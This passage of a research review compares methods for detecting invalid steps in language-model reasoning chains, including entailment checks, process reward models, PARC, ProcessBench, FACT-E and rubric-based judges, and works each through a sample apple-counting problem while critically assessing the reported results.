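Checking each step in a chain for errors requires only the question and the chain, not access to the model. However, it can't detect a chain whose steps are correct but don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

The following chain for Sara's apples has one wrong step that the different methods should catch:

1. Sara picks 12 + 8 = 20 apples on the two days.
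2. Five of them are small, so she picks 20 − 5 = 15 apples in all.
3. The answer is 15.

Step 2 has correct arithmetic but doesn't follow from the question. Step 3 follows from step 2 and is wrong only because step 2 is wrong.

### Entailment checks

An entailment check tests whether the question and the earlier steps support the next step. It usually uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text supports another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For step 2, the first text is the question plus step 1, and the second is the claim that Sara picks 15 apples in all. The correct label is contradiction, because small apples still count and the total is already 20. That inference may be too hard for a classifier trained on pairs of ordinary sentences. A check that compares only neighbouring steps also lacks the question, and "12 +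 8 = 20" alone doesn't contradict "20 − 5 = 15".

ROSCOE and ReCEval, two early examples from 2023, score chains partly in this way and need no reference solution. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* that these methods generally produce one score for the whole chain. A low score for Sara's chain therefore wouldn't show that step 2 was at fault.

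*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* used a standard entailment classifier on FaithCoT-Bench. The average entailment score identified unfaithful chains no better than guessing (AUROC 0.493, compared with 0.782 for the prompted judge), but this doesn't measure how well entailment checks find invalid steps.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It might give the three steps of Sara's chain 0.95, 0.10 and 0.30. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5, which here is step 2.

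To get one score for a whole chain, researchers multiply the step scores or take the lowest, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both methods for different models. For Sara's chain, the product is about 0.03 and the minimum is 0.10. Multiplying penalises long chains. A chain of thirty steps that each score 0.97 gets 0.40, while a two-step chain with scores of 0.97 and 0.50 gets 0.49, even though only the short chain has a doubtful step.

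The scores depend on the labels used in training. For the PRM800K dataset, people labelled the steps of solutions to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and estimates how often the model reaches the right answer. If seven of eight continuations from step 1 reach the right answer, 20, but only one of eight from step 2 does, the steps are labelled 7/8 and 1/8.

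This works only if the model rarely recovers from a mistake. A reasoning model might write "wait, the small apples count too" after step 2 and answer 20 in seven of eight attempts, which would give the wrong step the same label as the right one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also object in *ProcessBench* that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, and that a continuation can reach the right answer through further wrong steps.

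### Checking a step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC), checks each step only against its premises, the earlier steps it uses. They cite the GSM-IC finding that irrelevant sentences distract models solving a problem, and reason that irrelevant steps could also distract a model checking the reasoning.

A language model first lists the premises of every step, which turns the chain into a dependency graph. It then checks each step's calculation on its own and the step's logic against its premises. A program then uses the graph to mark an otherwise correct step as an "accumulation error" if any of its premises is wrong. In Sara's chain, step 2 should pass the calculation check and fail the logic check, because the five small apples are already part of the 20. Step 3 is then an accumulation error. The iGSM checker described earlier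 uses a program to make a similar comparison, but it works only on generated problems.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on chains that Llama 3.1 8B had written for GSM8K, MATH and two other sets of math problems. The chains included some with right answers, some with wrong answers, and some into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the steps. When the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with five of its error labels.

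Restricting the context to premises raised average accuracy in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, for instance, rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. The table shows where GPT-4o's improvement came from on GSM8K chains with naturally wrong answers.

| Type of step | Accuracy with the whole chain | Accuracy with premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
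| Contains its own error | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Most of the gain is in accumulation errors, which the program labels using the graph. When the model was given the whole chain, it had to recognise these errors unaided. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the program's labelling, and GPT-4o still missed nearly half of the steps that contained their own error. The narrower context also made weak models reject more sound steps. On GSM8K chains with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

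Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Using premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains with planted errors, compared with 65.2% in chains with natural errors. This weakens any test that uses planted errors to evaluate a judge, such as C2-Faith.

PARC's graphs are designed to find errors, but in *Two Regimes*, graphs of this kind did little better than guessing at identifying unfaithful chains. Poor extraction of premises probably isn't the reason, because the model that extracted them found 82% of the premises in PARC's labels.

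### Finding the first wrong step: ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests process reward models and prompted judges on the same task. Each of its 3,400 cases is a problem with a step-by-step solution, and the model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. For Sara's chain, the correct output is step 2. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solutions were generated by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

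Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened in about 30% of cases. Even among the solutions they kept, locating an error was harder than confirming that there was none. For Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

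#### Right answers with a wrong step

Half of the solutions for each set reach the correct final answer, so the benchmark shows how often a solution with a correct answer contains a wrong step.

| Problems | Solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% |

The shares may be underestimates, because experts disagreed more about flawed solutions and the discarded cases probably contained more of them. But experts could also mark a step wrong for omitting a necessary justification, so some solutions counted as flawed may have gaps rather than false statements. All the solutions come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be lower for current models. The increase with difficulty is more likely to hold for current models, since it appeared for every model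 that wrote solutions.

#### How the score works

ProcessBench's F1 score differs from the one used for FaithCoT-Bench. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model locates the error and the share of sound solutions it marks as correct. A model that marks every solution as correct scores 0 because it locates no errors. In the comparison published in *GPRM* (2026), OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88.9% on flawed solutions and 97.9% on sound ones in GSM8K, which gives an F1 of 93.2.

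A judge scores only if it locates the error correctly. One that rejects Sara's chain but wrongly places the error in step 3 gets no credit, although its verdict would be enough for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

It is also lenient in one respect, because a judge can often detect a flawed solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. On GSM8K, 200 of the 207 flawed solutions end in a wrong answer, as do 500 of 759 on Omni-MATH. The judge must still find the flawed step, but a wrong answer strongly suggests that there is one. Scoring flawed solutions with right answers separately would show how well a judge does without that hint.

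#### Judges and process reward models compared

The table gives F1 scores from December 2024. Zheng and colleagues prompted o1-mini and GPT-4o to act as judges, and the other two columns give scores for process reward models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Problems | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Trained on human labels | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 79.2 | 68.2 | 47.9 |
| MATH | 88.9 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 29.5 |
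| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 24.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 23.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 61.9 | 56.5 | 31.5 |

Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help. One solution claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that averaged 71.5, tested the formula with 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the faulty step. Process reward models like those in the table score each step without any such working.

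Zheng and colleagues credit human labels for the advantage of the model trained on them. The base model could also matter, but a Skywork model also built on Qwen2.5-Math averaged only 42.1, so the base model can't explain the whole gap.

Newer work mostly improves on process reward models. *GPRM* describes one that writes out its judgement of each step and adds the verdict to the context for the next. If it rejected step 2 of Sara's chain, that verdict would be in its context when it judged step 3, but a mistaken verdict would carry forward in the same way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model without step labels that beats the paper's own judge baseline by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. Human labels still seem valuable. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the best overall result came from a model with additional large-scale step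 labels, and a model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly.

The best score found for a prompted judge is still o1-mini's 87.9, which *GPRM* repeats in its November 2026 comparison. Since o1-mini is more than two years old, the score probably reflects which models researchers have tested more than what current models can do.

Most judges are better at approving sound solutions than at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.3 70B approved 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the first wrong step in only 28.2% of the flawed ones.

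### Comparing a chain with a spoiled copy: FACT-E

A judge may approve a chain because it is fluent or resembles the judge's own writing. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to cancel out this bias by having the judge compare two continuations of the same chain. They cut the chain after one step and have a model write a new ending with a deliberate error. The model then judges whether the original or the new ending follows better from the shared beginning. The method uses five kinds of error, illustrated here with the apple problem.

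| Injected error | What it changes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation error | A calculation or procedure | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Conceptual swap | One concept for another | Apples picked become apples left over |
| Misgeneralisation | A specific fact becomes a false rule | Small fruit never counts towards a total |
| Reordered logic | The order of the steps | The total comes before the two days' counts |
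| Contradiction | Adds a claim that conflicts with a known fact | Sara picked nothing on Tuesday |

The chain's "intra-chain faithfulness", F, is the share of comparisons that the original ending wins. C is the model's average confidence that the chain reaches the correct answer, counting an attempt as zero if the model judges that it doesn't. The final score is F × C. If the original ending wins 8 of 10 comparisons and C is 0.9, the chain scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

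Sara's chain shows a weakness in F. If the cut comes after step 1, the original ending subtracts 5 from 20 and answers 15. The spoiled ending might multiply 20 by 5 and answer 100. A sensible judge could prefer 15, and the wrong step would earn a point because the alternative is more absurd. C would then have to catch the error, which the model can do by recognizing that 15 is the wrong answer. Checking the answer would help less with the chain in which 12 + 8 = 25 and 25 − 5 = 20, because the answer there is right.

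Sun and colleagues call the injected error an instrumental variable, a term from causal statistics for something that affects an outcome only through the factor under study. The term is doubtful because they also say the error influences both the steps and the judge's evaluation. The method is easier to defend as a plain comparison. Giving both endings the same beginning and a similar style should reduce the effect of a judge's preference for familiar writing, but it can't help a judge that doesn't notice the injected error.

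#### Choosing among chains

In the first experiment, the method selected one chain from several candidates for each question. The "standard" version cuts the chain after every step, and the "lightweight" version makes at most three cuts. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 78.7% | 83.0% | 92.4% |
| Self-consistency | 82.8% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
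| FACT-E, lightweight | 85.5% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| FACT-E, standard | 86.6% | 84.0% | 91.8% |

The gains are plausible but small for the size of the test. Sun and colleagues report using 500 questions per task, but nearly all the MATH percentages match a whole number of correct answers out of 366. With either number of questions, a score around 85% has a standard error close to 2 points. The standard version checks more of each chain than the lightweight version, yet with DeepSeek-V3 it scored 84.9% on CommonsenseQA and the lightweight version scored 89.0%. This suggests that differences of a few points can be due to chance.

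Selecting by C alone lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The comparisons therefore seem to help, but much of the selection could depend on asking the model whether the answer is right.

#### Filtering noisy examples

The second experiment used NoRa, whose worked examples contain irrelevant or inaccurate thoughts. FACT-E scored each example and removed those below a threshold before the model saw the test question. With up to three noisy examples per prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on NoRa's mathematics questions rose from 86.4% to 93.4%, compared with 87.8% for the best rival method. On the family-relations questions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed (82.6% to 83.0%). With up to five noisy examples, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the filter than without it.

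Sun and colleagues conclude that FACT-E reliably detects flawed reasoning, but these figures measure answer accuracy after filtering. Accuracy can improve because the filter removed some bad examples, even if it also removed good ones. Counting how many noisy and clean examples fell below the threshold would test detection directly.

### What judges grade as faithfulness

FACT-E uses "faithfulness" to mean the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is validity in this report's terms. The word is used the same way in the grading instructions, or rubrics, that researchers give to model judges.

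In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade chains from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Their rubric defines faithfulness as reasoning that is internally consistent, follows logical rules and stays on the problem without hidden shortcuts. Coherence means the steps flow logically, and utility means each step is correct and helps solve the problem. Step 2 of Sara's chain would lose marks under all three definitions.

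The grades overlap, as their definitions do. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlations between faithfulness, coherence and utility ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Ranking the nine models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four grades (a correlation of 0.994). Factuality, which covers invented facts and misread questions, correlated less strongly with the other grades (0.35 to 0.61).

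Averaging over many chains usually raises correlations, so the grades may differ more on single chains. The judge also gives all four grades in one reply, so a poor impression of a chain could lower all of them. In either case, a high average for "faithfulness" from this rubric adds almost no information to the average for "coherence".

Two of the printed examples show how poorly the grade can measure faithfulness. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to find the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 and add 11. It first calculated the factor as 4, expressed doubt about it, recalculated it as 12 and correctly answered 23. The judge gave the chain 2 out of 5 for faithfulness because the chain contradicted and repeated itself. Yet a chain that includes an error and its correction may accurately record how the model reached its answer. Some chains from Phi-4-reasoning also scored 2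 because the model kept repeating itself after solving the problem. That repetition is a fault in the writing and gives no evidence about how the model reached the answer.

Pathak and colleagues compared the judge's grades with those of ten people and found that 78% were within one point of each other. Two graders choosing at random on the five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, so the correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge and the people broadly agreed. But the people used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement can't show that the rubric measures faithfulness. The judge and the people also saw the correct answer, which could have influenced their grades.

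Pathak and colleagues found that the judge's scores barely correlated with a process reward model's across all chains (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they kept only the chains the models were most confident in. Two methods meant to assess reasoning quality can therefore disagree on most of the chains a model writes.

### Robustness and contradictions in one test

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) combines a noise test with an entailment check. Its framework, RQEval, scores seven models on 975 questions from GSM8K, two other benchmarks and a synthetic set. The six scores measure accuracy, consistency of answers across samples, token efficiency, similarity of reasoning chains across attempts, robustness, and contradictions between steps.

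To measure robustness, a program rewords each question in up to three ways, by replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, or translating the question into French and back. The robustness score is the share of rewordings that the model answers correctly, counting only questions it answered correctly in their original wording. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so part of any drop in accuracy would occur even without rewording. To detect contradictions, a small natural language inference model compares each sentence of the chain with the next. The coherence score is 1 minus the average share of pairs it labels as contradictions.

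Robustness rose with accuracy across the 28 combinations of model and dataset (a correlation of 0.63). Coherence was unrelated to accuracy (−0.08) and had no clear relation to robustness (−0.23, 95% interval −0.59 to 0.16). Şenol and colleagues interpret this as a sign that coherence captures information that accuracy doesn't. But a score full of random errors would also be unrelated to the other measures, and some of the figures suggest that coherence is such a score.

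DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly, but its coherence score was 0.68, so about a third of the pairs of neighbouring sentences were counted as contradictions. In ProcessBench, human experts found a wrong step in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, even though weaker models wrote them. Most of the contradictions must therefore be false alarms. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences could easily label "Janet has 16 eggs" and "Janet has 9 eggs left" a contradiction.

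Short replies have the opposite problem, because a one-sentence reply automatically scores 1. Phi-2 had the lowest accuracy of the seven models (42.6%) and the highest coherence (0.86), and brief answers may partly explain its high coherence. Combining noise tests with checks of the steps is a good idea, but this coherence score is too unreliable to show whether noise makes chains less valid. RQEval also computes the score only for the original questions. Running a better checker on the chains for both the original and reworded questions would test the effect of noise more directly.

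### Steps that rely on everyday knowledge

ProcessBench and PARC cover only mathematics, and RQEval takes its everyday questions from StrategyQA. CommonsenseQA is harder for all these methods because its chains depend on facts that the question doesn't contain. A chain answering the question about where Sammy would find people might state that race tracks draw crowds on race days. This is true, but an entailment check should label it neutral, since neither the question nor an earlier step supports it. PARC would find no premises for it. There is also no obvious reason to expect a process reward model trained on mathematical solutions to score it well.

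The studies that do include CommonsenseQA rely on a prompted judge, probably because it can use its own knowledge. FACT-E's most striking result is on this dataset, where GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.4% when FACT-E selected the five worked examples in the prompt. The three newer models gained 1 point or less. These figures measure whether the selected examples help a model answer, and a chain can be a helpful example even if one of its claims is false.

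Pathak and colleagues directly graded the 10% of CommonsenseQA chains in which each model was most confident. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 33.4 out of 100 on CommonsenseQA and 84.5 on GSM8K. Of the six benchmarks, CommonsenseQA was also the one where a model's score was hardest to predict from its scores on the other five (the correlation was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with nine models). Results from mathematics are therefore a weak guide to the quality of commonsense chains.

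Neither study has human labels for individual CommonsenseQA steps, so neither provides figures like ProcessBench's for correct answers whose reasoning contains a wrong step.
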